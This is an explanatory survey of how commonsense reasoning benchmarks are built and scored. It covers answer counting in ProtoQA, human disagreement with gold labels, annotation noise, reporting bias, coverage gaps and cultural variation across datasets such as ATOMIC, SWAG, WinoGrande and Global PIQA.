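A model responds with a ranked list. Each answer earns as many points as there are people in the matching group, but each group counts only once. The score is the total as a percentage of the most points that the same number of answers could earn. "Grab a shower" and "eggs and coffee" would earn all 73 points available for two answers. "Shower" and "wash" would earn 43, or 59%. At the time, the most common answer from 30 new people earned 78.4% of the possible points on average, and the first answer from GPT-2, trained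 on the show's questions, earned 36.4%.

This design has no distractors whose style could differ from that of the right answers. However, the scoring method that Boratko and colleagues recommend, which matches answers using a dictionary of synonyms, almost never credited a wrong answer but recognised only 58% of the answers that human judges matched to a group. A model can therefore lose points for unusual wording.

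With 100 respondents, a share of 43% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the lead of showering over breakfast could be chance. Each person gave only one answer, so the 43 are the people who thought of showering first. Somebody who answered "breakfast" probably expects people to wash as well. All the workers were in the United States. Boratko and colleagues also dropped any question for which the eight largest groups of answers held fewer than 85 of the 100, which excluded the situations where answers varied most.

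Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *Every Answer Matters* with Commonsense Frame Completion. They used a parser to find details that short sentences about daily life leave out, such as the purpose, place or instrument of an action. They then asked 100 people to supply each of 101 missing details. For instance, if someone puts water on the burner to boil, the water is probably in a kettle or a pot, and less probably in a cup.

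They compare a model's answers with people's by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where P(x) is the share of people whose answer falls in group *x*, and Q(x) is the model's share. Take the 43, 30 and 27% of people who mentioned washing, breakfast and anything else. A model that produces these answers 45, 30 and 25% of the time has a divergence of about 0.001, using natural logarithms. One that produces them 90, 6 and 4% of the time has a divergence of about 0.68, although it puts the three groups in the same order. ProtoQA's score, which depends on the ranked list, would not tell the two apart.

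Cheng and colleagues also calculated how many answers each question needed. With 100 answers and at most eight groups, the probability that the sample diverges from the population by 0.2 or more is below 5%. This bound is loose, since it allows a sample split 80 to 20 when the population is split evenly, but the typical error is much smaller. The answers cost 15 cents each, or 15 dollars per question. ProtoQA's answers cost five dollars per question, and an entire CommonsenseQA question cost 33 cents.

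The dataset is still in use, though not always with its full scoring. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) tests models on the dataset's 55 public questions but compares only how people and models rank the answers, so it again treats the 45% model and the 90% model alike.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues measures the share of people who accept a statement, rather than the share who come up with it themselves. Each participant judged 50 ready-made statements, which works out at about 23 judgments per statement. Researchers can use a survey like this to find that nearly everyone accepts something hardly anyone would have volunteered, but only if they thought to include the statement.

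### One spilled dinner in three datasets

Each design would produce a different record of Alex's spilled food. The answers in the question-switching row are Sap and colleagues' examples; the other two rows, including the counts, are invented.

| Design | Stored as right | Stored as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong ending | Alex mopped up the mess. | Alex danced in the mess. |
| Question switching | mop up | have slippery hands; get ready to eat |
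| Many answers with counts | clean up (61), make or order other food (24), call the dog (9), sit down and cry (6) | nothing |

A researcher learns from the first record that one worker expected mopping and that the validators found it sensible. If the task had gone to one of the 24 people who thought of other food, the gold answer might have been that Alex ordered a pizza, and nothing in the record would indicate that most people would have said something else. No one expected the dancing. The dog could appear as either the right ending or a silly wrong one, depending on the worker.

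Question switching also stores a single answer about what comes next, but its distractors record what other people thought had happened before the accident, provided that the file keeps the question each answer came from. Only the third record shows that most people answered with cleaning up and a minority with calling the dog. It can still miss people who would call the dog after cleaning up.

Cues and sampling therefore need different remedies. Editing from shared text weakens cues in the wording, and mirroring removes cues in the answers alone, but neither measures how common an expectation is. Question switching and Possible Stories reduce the cues and preserve more of what people consider possible, but they do not measure how many people think so. Only designs that collect and count many answers address both problems, because they need no distractors and keep each answer's share of the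 responses. Those shares still describe only the first thoughts of the people who took part.

Researchers who want a multiple-choice test could combine counting with question switching. They would ask 100 people what Alex will do next and another 100 what happened before, then take the gold answer from the first list and the distractors from the second. At ProtoQA's rate, the answers would cost ten dollars. If "get ready to eat" appeared in both lists, researchers would see the overlap in the counts before anyone marked that answer wrong.

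## Do other people agree with the gold answers?

Few datasets have a hundred counted answers per question, but researchers can still measure how widely people agree with the gold answers by giving the items to new groups. The results depend on whether participants see one answer or all of them, and on whether researchers count individual responses or majority votes.

### One answer at a time

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) drew 125 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA and collected 5,000 ratings of the answers from workers in the United States. A worker saw a question with only one of its answers and rated that answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with 3 meaning plausible and 4 likely. Each answer got five ratings, and nobody rated two answers to the same question. In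 a separate task, workers saw the question with all its answers and picked the best one. Each question got five votes, and five more if no answer led by at least two.

In both datasets, the answer with the highest average rating differed from the gold answer on 28 of the 125 questions, or 22.4%. One of these questions is about Ash, who failed a test, then retook it and made up for the failure. Asked how Ash will feel, workers gave "proud", which is not the gold answer, an average rating of 4.8, compared with 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished".

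When workers saw all the answers together, their majority vote matched the gold answer on more than 87% of the questions in each dataset, and about 70% of the time even on questions where the ratings had favoured another answer. The ratings and the vote both disagreed with the gold answer on only 6 or 7% of all the questions, so the ratings alone don't show that a fifth of the gold answers are mistaken.

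The ratings were also close. When the top-rated answer was not the gold one, it led the gold answer by only about half a point, calculated from the averages that Palta and colleagues report. With five raters, one person choosing 2 instead of 5 is enough to produce such a lead. Different people rated the different answers, so one group may have been stricter than another.

Chance is only part of the explanation, however. Palta and colleagues read all 56 of these questions and an equal number of others. Many of the 56 either were ambiguous, because a reader had to assume something the text left out, or had an answer that did not fit the question. Most of the others had no prominent problem. The researchers sorted the questions themselves, so their expectations may have influenced the results, but the votes provide some independent support. The closer the two highest ratings were, the less the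 voters agreed on the best answer (correlation of about 0.4 in both datasets).

Questions where the ratings and gold answer diverge lower models' scores more than people's. On Social IQa, nine models from 2024 or earlier averaged 54% on these questions and 84% on the rest, while the human majority scored 71% and 94%. A model that answers that Ash will be proud is marked wrong even though it agrees with the raters, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable answers. Filtering with AFLite can make this worse because it tends to keep disputed items.

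Even an undisputed gold answer may represent a fairly weak expectation. Gold answers in Social IQa had an average rating of 3.86, slightly below "likely". An answer can be the best of three options without describing something people would expect to happen.

### Individuals and majorities

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) found much lower agreement in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*. They had 117 people judge 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, most of them about social situations, morality or humour. Individual responses matched the gold label 69.7% of the time on average, and 68% of the time on Social IQa. Agreement was lowest, at 45%, for judging whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50%.

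Part of the gap between this 68% and Palta and colleagues' 87% comes from majority voting. If each person had an independent 68% chance of choosing the gold answer, the majority of five people would choose it about 81% of the time. A majority vote can therefore make a gold answer look more widely shared than it is. The rest may come from the small sample of questions or from the response format, because Ying and colleagues had people rate each answer on a slider from 0 to 100 instead of choosing one.

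Sliders can record mild judgments that a vote between two labels can't. One item asks whether it is supportive to say that there is nothing wrong with the quotations or with discussing the artist's work. The gold label is "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, and most ratings were between 50 and 100. Many people evidently found it mildly supportive.

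### How much is noise?

In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) tried to measure disagreement more systematically. They took the term "noise" from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who use it for variation between judgments that should be identical. Level noise arises when some people say yes more readily than others, and pattern noise when people differ about particular cases, as when one judge is harsh on fraud and another on assault.

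The audit covered two labelling conditions. In the laboratory condition, three doctoral students and three of the researchers labelled 2,379 prompts about holidays abroad, camping, bad weather and dental cleaning. The prompts formed eight datasets, half true-or-false and half using a four-point scale for how well an answer fits. In the online condition, 244 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 2,000 short sentences from the ComVE benchmark were plausible. ComVE's sentences come in pairs, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", but the workers saw each one alone. Each sentence got five judgments.

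Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that pattern noise dominates in both conditions. Their figures support the general idea, but their adjusted measure of pattern noise is hard to interpret. It measures how unevenly disagreement is spread across the prompts, so it would be zero if people disagreed equally about every prompt. They also add the residual variation to the squares of the other two components without squaring it. On a common scale, the residual is larger than their adjusted pattern noise in seven of the eight laboratory datasets.

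A simpler calculation from the same figures avoids this problem:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt

Answers should vary between prompts, because some prompts are true and others false. Variation within a prompt is disagreement between people. In the four-point dataset on holidays abroad, the total variance is 0.209 and the variance between prompts is 0.145, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.064, or 31%. Across the eight datasets, the share is 27 to 33%. Level noise, which comes from some people saying yes more often than others, contributes only 0.001 of the 0.064, so nearly all the disagreement is about particular prompts. The exception is the four-point dataset on bad weather, where level noise accounts for about a third of the disagreement.

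In other words, two randomly chosen annotators would disagree on 15 to 19% of the laboratory prompts and about 18% of the online sentences. The laboratory condition was supposed to give better labels, but its annotators spent only 15 to 35 minutes on each dataset, or roughly three to nine seconds per prompt, so they may not have been much more careful than the crowdworkers.

#### Slips or disputed sentences

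The online judgments allow a rough test of whether carelessness explains the disagreement. All five workers agreed on 1,249 of the 2,000 sentences, one dissented on 497, and two dissented on 254. If every sentence had one obvious answer and workers got it wrong at random 9% of the time, about 1,250 sentences would be unanimous, which matches the data. But only about 134 would split three to two, roughly half the actual number.

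Disagreement therefore clusters on certain sentences, such as one about a dog playing volleyball, which some workers considered plausible. Workers who answered "plausible" to nearly everything could also produce some of this clustering, because their errors would all be on implausible sentences.

#### The effect on scores

Kejriwal and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each of these three groups. Its answers matched the workers' majority on 95% of the unanimous sentences, 90% of those with one dissenter and 70% of those with two. They matched ComVE's original labels on 95%, 86% and 76%. The choice of labels changed its score by up to six points within a group, but the changes went in opposite directions, and when the groups are weighted by their actual sizes, ChatGPT scores between 90 and 91% with either set of labels.

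They also scored each laboratory annotator against the majority of the other five. These scores are uncertain by about three to five points, which they take as a sign of how much noise matters. Most of that uncertainty, however, comes from the limited number of prompts. An annotator who agrees with the majority on 90% of 300 prompts has a margin of error of 3.4 points, whatever caused the disagreements.

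Noise matters more when researchers compare models with similar scores. Kejriwal and colleagues mention several models that were less than one point apart on the Cosmos QA leaderboard. Relabelling a small share of disputed questions could reverse the ranking of models that close, even if the average score barely changed.

### Everyday claims

Benchmark items give people a set of answers chosen by a researcher. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts instead asked whether people accept ordinary statements. Their research group, CSSLab, describes the work in its summary, *Commonsensicality*, as a test of whether common sense is common. Nguyen and colleagues later used people's ratings of these statements to evaluate language models.

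Whiting and Watts recruited 2,141 people on Mechanical Turk in September 2022 and kept 2,046 who completed two further tests and said they had answered honestly. All but ten of the recruits were in the United States. About 62% of the final sample had at least a four-year college degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one. The results describe this group, which is not representative of Americans, let alone of people in general.

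Of the 4,407 statements, 1,278 came from ATOMIC and ConceptNet, and the rest came from news, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and two rounds of writing by online participants. Each person gave their own view of 50 statements and predicted the majority view.

Each statement has a consensus score, an awareness score and a combined score, which the researchers call commonsensicality:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

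awareness = share who correctly predict the majority's answer

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 thought that most others would agree. Consensus is 2 × (0.864 − 0.5), or 73%, and awareness is 95%, so the combined score is 83%. A statement that splits people evenly scores zero because its consensus is zero, however well people predict each other's answers. The median statement scored 70%. Statements about facts scored about nine points higher on average than opinions, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech.

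Each person also has a score, which is the geometric mean of their consensus (the share of statements on which they side with the majority) and their awareness (the share on which they correctly predict the majority's view). The median score was 79%. Scores varied considerably, but some of the variation is due to chance. Someone who would side with the majority on 80% of all the statements could easily do so on anywhere from 69% to 91% of a random sample of 50.

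Several of the statements taken from ATOMIC are also ungrammatical because of the template that turned database entries into sentences. In one, Max "intends to to be employed". A worker who rejects this statement may object to the wording and still expect someone who accepts a job to want one.

#### Models among the raters

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions and scored them as they would people. Twenty-five fell below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and did better than 64.5% of the people, while Claude 3 Opus did better than about a third. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they don't know how a model would rank within a different group, such as American college students.

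This ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Thirty-four of the models date from June 2024 or earlier. The exception is GPT-5, from August 2025, which the researchers told to answer without explanation or reasoning. Current models may do better or worse. We can't infer which from greater general ability, because the models' scores in this study were only weakly related to how much users liked their answers in general.

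The researchers also treated each model as a simulated population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 70%, they counted 70% of its population as agreeing with the statement. They then correlated the statements' commonsensicality in this population with the human scores. The highest correlation for any model was 0.43, and GPT-4o's was 0.13, while two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. Many models put nearly all their probability on one answer, so their simulated populations were almost unanimous where people were divided.

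Nguyen and colleagues take the 0.60 as evidence of how much people differ. But the figure is also low because each half contained only 11 or 12 ratings per statement. Correcting for this with the standard Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.75 for the full set of ratings. A model that predicted the population perfectly could reach a correlation of about 0.87 with the human scores. So the 0.60 somewhat understates how much people agree on what is common sense, and also how far the best model was from the achievable maximum.

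### Questions about something else

Agreement is a poor standard for some items because they test facts. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) recount the argument of Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who surveyed commonsense benchmarks, that many of them contain encyclopedic or expert knowledge. For example, CommonsenseQA 2.0, a later collection of yes-or-no questions, includes the claim that electrons are smaller than mesons. The gold answer stays the same even if most people get it wrong. But for the question of whether Alex will mop up the spilled food, the only available standard is what people expect.

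To estimate how common such questions are, Do and colleagues had three postgraduate researchers classify 100 items from each of CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0. They counted knowledge as common sense mainly if people acquire it through their own experience and share it as a belief that nobody has formally established. By this standard, 27% of the CommonsenseQA items (±9 points) and 56% of the CommonsenseQA 2.0 items (±10 points) were not about common sense.

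They later classified 300 items from each dataset to compare four models. The accuracies they report imply that 67 of the CommonsenseQA items (22%) and 190 of the items from the other dataset (63%) were not about common sense, which is consistent with the smaller samples. On CommonsenseQA, all four models scored one to seven points lower on the commonsense questions than on the rest. With only 67 questions in the latter group, gaps of this size could be due to chance.

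Do and colleagues also looked at 50 HellaSwag items from how-to articles and judged that about half required specialised knowledge. Their scheme counts "Mountains are high" as common sense, but not a dictionary definition of a mountain. They also quote Davis for the alternative view that the boundaries of common sense are too vague to be worth making precise. A different group of experts could reasonably classify the items differently and get quite different percentages.

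### Three explanations for disagreement

People may reject a gold answer because somebody was careless, because the item is ambiguous, or because people expect different things. Researchers should correct careless labels and rewrite ambiguous items. If expectations differ, they should keep all the answers and score models against the whole distribution.

Carelessness surely explains some of the disagreement, but the clustering in ComVE suggests it doesn't explain all of it. For Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, the best evidence points to ambiguity, because Palta and colleagues found a problem in most of the disputed questions. The case that people have different expectations is strongest where they are divided but confident. Ying and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with every judgment. On some items about irony and fantasy worlds, people clustered at both ends of the scale and were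 highly confident. On many other items, people confidently chose a middle value, which suggests they held a graded belief and were not just unsure.

Confidence alone can't settle the question, since two people may confidently read the same sentence in different ways. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes an older method that helps. Five workers see an item with its existing label and a likely alternative, and each can choose either label, both or neither. If most workers choose the alternative, the label is probably wrong. If most choose "both", the item has more than one good answer, which would have looked like disagreement if workers had been forced to choose one.

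Asking the same people again would be the most informative design. Suppose 70 of 100 people say Ash will feel proud and 30 say relieved. A month later, they answer the question again and rate their confidence. They then see a version that adds a missing fact, such as that Ash would have been expelled for failing a second time.

| Explanation | Second answer | Confidence | With the missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
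| Carelessness | Often changes | Tells little | Disagreement remains |
| Ambiguity | May change | Often low | Disagreement shrinks |
| Different expectations | Usually the same | Often high | Disagreement remains |

If each answer were a random draw with a 30% chance of "relieved", about nine of the 30 people would give that answer again, whereas nearly all of them would if they really expected relief. None of the studies described here combines repeated questions, confidence ratings and clarified items, so nobody can yet say how much of the disagreement each explanation accounts for.

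Even this design can't fully separate ambiguity from different expectations. A reader who isn't told why the test mattered has to assume a reason, and readers may assume different ones. One may picture a student who narrowly escaped expulsion, and another may picture a student with something to prove. Supplying the missing fact would make them agree, but it would also hide the difference in their default assumptions, which is part of what a commonsense dataset is supposed to record.

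Plausibility ratings, like surveys of statements, don't show what people would anticipate unprompted. Whiting and Watts's collection includes the statement that the last thing you do when you take a shower is dry off. Most people would probably accept this, but they might not mention it if asked what happens after someone turns off the water. To measure both what people accept and what they anticipate, researchers could have one group continue a situation in their own words and another group rate the continuations. If 90% of the raters accept an event but only 2% of the writers mention it, people recognise the event as normal, but a model that never predicts it may still match what they anticipate.

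## Which expectations are never collected

Some expectations that nearly everyone would accept never enter a dataset, because nobody wrote them down. A dataset's coverage is the share of people's expectations that it contains. Nobody can calculate it directly, since that would take a complete list of what people expect. But word counts, the number of people who answered each question, and the number of items researchers discarded give some idea of what is missing.

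### The obvious

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured reporting bias by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Phrases like "her eyes" were about 390 times as common as those like "her spleen", although nearly everyone has both. The counts are crude, since "was late" can also refer to the time of day, but the differences are very large.

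Crash mentions in the web text can be compared with official figures. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. It contained about 2.7 mentions for each motorcycle crash and 7,300 for each plane crash. These ratios are rough because the text also covers other years and countries.

Gordon and Van Durme explain the pattern by people's habits of leaving out what their listeners already know and talking about what interests them. A speaker will mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. Interest can matter more than rarity, so people report that a forest fire destroyed homes, even if this is no surprise, and ignore an unusual scratch on somebody's arm. People may never state some knowledge at all, such as the fact that they can't grab things out of reach.

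Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models could partly make up for what texts leave unsaid about common actions and properties, but overestimated very rare ones. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested larger models, including GPT-3, on the typical colours of objects and concluded that they can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. People who have to learn such facts from language can also have difficulty. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) mentions research on blind people, whose beliefs about the usual colours of animals are consistent with the poor colour information in sighted people's language.

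Sap and colleagues turned to crowdworkers for ATOMIC to avoid reporting bias. This probably works better when the questions are specific. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) describes a dataset built by asking people directly for the typical colours of objects. Someone asked "What colour is a banana?" will say yellow, even if they would never mention a yellow banana in conversation. An open question leaves people to decide what is worth mentioning, so they may again leave out the obvious.

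In feature-listing studies, psychologists ask people to write down the properties of ordinary things. For a robin, people list that it has wings, flies, eats worms and has a red breast. They list few properties that are true of a great many things, so they would presumably leave out that a robin has a weight. They may think the task is to tell robins apart from other things, or the distinctive properties may come to mind first. They also leave out details that are hard to put into words, such as exactly how an animal moves.

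Researchers then remove some of the properties people list. In one large collection, about 725 people described 541 living and nonliving things, and only properties that at least five people listed for the same thing were kept. If 30 people describe each thing, a property that 10% of the population would list has only about an 18% chance of being listed by at least five of them.

ATOMIC's questions are more specific than a request to describe a robin, but much less specific than a question about a banana's colour. Workers had to say what PersonX needed to do before an event, and could choose which needs to mention. The few published examples for making somebody's coffee include putting the coffee in the filter but not fetching water or a cup, though the full entry may well include both. The feature-listing studies are also indirect evidence about ATOMIC, because they concern things rather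 than events.

A direct test would take a few hundred needs and consequences that nearly everyone accepts and count how many of them ATOMIC's workers wrote down. Researchers could find candidates in sentences about failed expectations, which Gordon and Van Durme recommend as a source of commonsense knowledge. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" evidently expected it to break. Writers also take some expectations for granted, as in "Both my legs hurt," which presupposes that the writer has two legs.

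### The less common

Expectations that only some people would mention are easy to miss by chance. If a share *p* of the population would list an expectation when asked, the probability that none of *n* randomly chosen people lists it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. ATOMIC collected each type of answer from up to three workers.

| Share who would list it | Missed by 3 people | Missed by 10 people | Missed by 100 people |
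|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 13% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Three people will miss about a third of the expectations that 30% of the population would list, and nearly three quarters of those that 10% would list. To have a 95% chance of recording an expectation that 10% would list, researchers would need 29 people.

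The share *p* depends on the form as well as on what people believe. ATOMIC's workers could give up to four answers, which makes each worker more likely to list a given expectation. If half the population expects coffee to make someone jittery but only a fifth of them would think to write it down, *p* is 10%. The formula also holds only if the workers are a random sample. If an expectation is common only among people who never take such tasks, hiring more workers will not help much.

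Sap and colleagues' totals also allow a rough estimate of how often further workers would write something new, though they don't make one themselves. The Good-Turing rule estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. For example, if 100 answers include 20 phrases that occur only once, the next answer has about a 20% chance of being a new phrase.

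Of ATOMIC's 309,515 different phrases, 262,159 occur only once, and the collection has 877,108 statements:

262,159 / 877,108 ≈ 0.30

By this calculation, if new workers answered the same questions, about 30% of their statements would use a phrase that appears nowhere in ATOMIC. These new phrases would mostly be rare, so the share of all possible different answers that ATOMIC is missing could be much larger than 30%.

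The 30% is probably too high. Many phrases that occur once are probably rewordings of others, and if half of them are, the estimate drops to about 15%. The total also leaves out repetitions, which the Good-Turing rule needs, and this inflates the estimate too. If three workers all wrote that PersonY would be "grateful" for the same coffee, their answers count as one observation, so a phrase that three people gave can look as if only one did.

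But the calculation also pools all the events, which hides other gaps. If "tired" occurs anywhere in ATOMIC, it counts as known, even for a long walk that no worker said would leave PersonX tired. The share of new answers for any single event could therefore be higher than the pooled estimate. A better calculation would use each worker's original answers, merge the synonyms and apply the rule to one event at a time. With three workers per event, the individual results would be very noisy, but their average would still be informative.

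### The surprising but real

Zellers and colleagues knew what had happened next in SWAG's videos and films, so they could compare it with what workers expected. In 26.3% of cases, the worker did not pick the real ending as one of the best two out of six. Workers also labelled 19.0% of the real endings "unlikely", which the instructions defined as sounding ridiculous or impossible. Some of these events may have been surprising. In other cases, the caption may have left out something visible in the video, or a film may have cut to a new scene. A different worker might also have accepted some of the rejected endings. The researchers measured agreement on the first 1,000 items, where two workers gave an ending the same rank (best, second best or neither) 72% of the time.

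Zellers and colleagues retried rejected items after replacing the generated endings that had beaten the real one, so a surprising event that first missed the top two could still get into SWAG if the new endings were bad enough. The published figures don't show how many events got in this way.

A test of what people expect can reasonably leave out events they find ridiculous. But people also expect occasional surprises, and SWAG doesn't record how often they should happen. Suppose a woman sits down at a piano, and in 80 of 100 such videos she plays, while in the other 20 she closes the lid, turns to talk to somebody or gets up again. If workers reject all 20 of the other endings, a model trained on the rest could become overconfident, treating it as almost certain that she will play when she does so only 80% of the time.

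### What the checks remove

The other datasets lost items in different ways, and the losses vary enormously.

| Stage | Before | After | Share kept | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories, approval | 49,895 | 49,255 | 99% | Researchers rejected the story |
| Story Cloze Test, validation | 13,500 | 3,742 | 28% | Raters did not all give the required marks |
| WinoGrande, validation | about 77,000 | about 53,000 | 68% | Workers chose the wrong answer, found the question ambiguous or could answer it by word association |
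| WinoGrande, hold-out | about 53,000 | about 47,000 | 89% | Researchers used 6,000 items to train the filter's model |
| WinoGrande, AFLite | about 47,000 | 12,282 | 26% | Classifiers could predict the answer, in most cases |

Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept a case in the Story Cloze Test only if three raters were unanimous about both endings, which removed nearly three quarters of the cases. The discarded cases were not necessarily bad. If each of the six marks independently had an 81% chance of being the required one, only 28% of the cases would survive.

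WinoGrande's final set contains only about 16% of the questions that workers wrote. Validation removed weak expectations, and AFLite removed some very regular ones. Sakaguchi and colleagues released about 31,000 of the questions that AFLite removed as extra training data, so researchers can still examine many of the regular expectations missing from the test. They discarded the 24,000 or so invalid questions, so researchers can't examine those.

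An archive of the discarded items, with the raters' marks, would help distinguish bad writing from minority expectations. If three raters reject an ending because it contradicts the story, it was probably a mistake, but if two accept it and one does not, it may be something most people expect.

### Situations nobody asked about

Asking people may reduce reporting bias in ATOMIC's answers, but the events they were asked about came from existing text, so the questions still reflect what people like to write about. If writers mention murder more often than breathing, a frequency threshold makes murder more likely to be included.

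The thresholds also exclude each rare event, even if rare events together make up a large part of life. ROCStories has nearly 250,000 sentences, so a phrase that occurs once in 60,000 sentences would fall short of the required five occurrences there and would be excluded unless it was common enough in the blogs or books. Replacing details with blanks helps a little. "Drinks ___ in the morning" covers unusual drinks, but a worker who sees it has to guess whether PersonX is drinking orange juice or whisky.

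SWAG's situations also come only from captions of films and of YouTube clips showing 203 types of activity, such as gymnastics or playing the guitar. People film a gymnastics routine far more readily than an hour of waiting for a bus. Zellers and colleagues dropped sentences that contained very rare words, had five words or fewer, or lacked a verb phrase. These rules make the data easier to process but remove short descriptions and unusual objects.

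ATOMIC omits most of the possible questions even about the events it includes. Workers wrote that someone who receives a marriage proposal "says yes", but nobody asked other workers what happens after PersonY says yes. In *Dense-ATOMIC*, Shen, Wu and Xia (2022) tried to fill such gaps. They first took three base events with all their answers and looked for a sensible relation between every pair of phrases. They found one in about one in eight of the pairs whose phrases came from different base events. They then used a model to find relations among the answers to 100 sampled events, and this alone raised the number of links in the whole collection from 696,321 to 1,967,373.

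Many of the new links are probably wrong. When people checked the model's predictions for the three events, they accepted 91% of the links between phrases from the same event but only 62% of those between phrases from different events. The new links are also a model's guesses about what people would say, since workers were never asked for them. But they suggest that a collection of 877,108 statements can leave out a great deal about the events it covers.

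A dataset's question types also determine what kinds of expectation it contains. Balogh (2026), in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, used text patterns to sort 2,000 sampled ATOMIC entries by the change they describe. Only 0.8% involved a change of place and 8.5% a change of possession, while 8.3% were about emotions. Another 76.9% fell into a generic group, so the sorting missed much of the detail. Balogh argues that wants, feelings and attributes dominate because of a basic structure of events. A simpler explanation is that most of ATOMIC's questions ask about these things. If workers had been asked questions such as where the cup is after PersonX drinks the coffee, they would have described far more changes of place.

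Sap and colleagues argue that models can fill the gaps by generalising to events outside the collection. They tested this by keeping some events out of the training data. Human judges accepted about 48% of the best model's answers for the held-out events, compared with 86% of the workers' answers. Current models would surely do much better than that 2018 result. But the held-out events had passed the same frequency thresholds as the training events, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can handle situations the thresholds excluded.

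### People nobody asked

In one of ATOMIC's published examples, PersonX needs to dial 911 before calling the police. This is a reasonable expectation for an American, but 911 is the wrong number in much of the world. Translating the example into another language would keep the error and make it look like a local expectation.

Asking people elsewhere produces different answers. In *PHALM*, Ide, Murata and colleagues (2023) built a similar collection in Japanese from scratch. They had 200 crowdworkers write a total of 257 everyday events, then had three workers each write one answer per event and question type. They used the results as examples for a Japanese language model, which wrote many more. In the finished collection, going to the office requires taking a train, and eating a meal requires pressing the switch on the rice cooker.

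Ide and colleagues present these two statements as signs of Japanese culture. The model wrote both, so they are weaker evidence than answers from Japanese workers would be. The part that workers wrote is also small. With one answer from each of three people, the collection will miss most minority expectations. It could miss driving to work, for example, which plenty of people in Japan do.

*Global PIQA* (2025) covers far more places. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote or checked everyday questions with one right and one wrong answer. The main part covers 136 language varieties. Most groups wrote new questions in their own language instead of translating English ones. One group spent a month adapting sentences its members had heard from family and friends. Another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural and realistic.

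The organisers labelled a question as culturally specific if it used words that do not translate well into English, involved particular traditions or sayings, or had an answer that probably varies by region. In the final set, 59.9% of the questions met at least one of these conditions. This is not an estimate of how much common sense varies between cultures, because the groups' instructions encouraged such questions and the organisers chose them first when they cut 29,100 questions to 100 per language variety.

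For a second part of *Global PIQA*, two native English speakers wrote questions meant to work in any culture, and the researchers translated them into 131 language varieties. They dropped six questions from every version because the English or a translation was ambiguous. One question depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. Two more questions would not work in Ekpeye, which has no terms for north, south, east and west.

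The scores give some evidence that models lack local knowledge as well as language skills. The best model's accuracy in Lingala was 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. In Plateau Malagasy, it was 95% and 76%. The local questions have two options and the translated ones four, so the local ones should have been easier to guess. But each group wrote its own questions, and some wrote harder ones than others. In Isoko, the gap was reversed, with 60% on the translated questions and 96% on the local ones.

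*Global PIQA* does not cover whole cultures either, and describes its questions as snapshots from the people who wrote them. Most of those people were language researchers, who may know little about how a farmer in their country waters a field. They had to write questions with one clearly right answer that an average speaker would know. This rules out customs that neighbours disagree about, just as unanimous validation did for the Story Cloze Test.

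Differences between groups within one country are easy to miss, even in a random sample. Suppose that 5% of a population would list an expectation that hardly anyone else shares. A random sample of 100 people has a more than 99% chance of including at least one person who lists it, but on average only about five people would. Researchers who merge or delete rare answers might remove it as noise. To measure it reliably, they would have to recruit more people from the group that shares it.

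#### Who gets described

A dataset can also contain many statements about a group without containing that group's own expectations. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked up 329 words for nationalities, genders, religions, professions and similar groups in two large collections of everyday knowledge, ConceptNet and GenericsKB. ConceptNet, the graph behind CommonsenseQA, originated in a project that asked web users for commonsense statements. GenericsKB consists of sentences from public websites.

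In both ConceptNet and GenericsKB, the number of statements per group ranges from zero to thousands. Based on the published totals, ConceptNet averages about 310 statements per group, with a standard deviation of 376. GenericsKB averages about 90, with a standard deviation of 488, so a few groups must account for a large share of its statements. Some of the difference between groups is harmless, because people have more reasons to write about teachers than about a rare profession. But a researcher who draws questions from such a collection will get hardly any about the groups with few statements.

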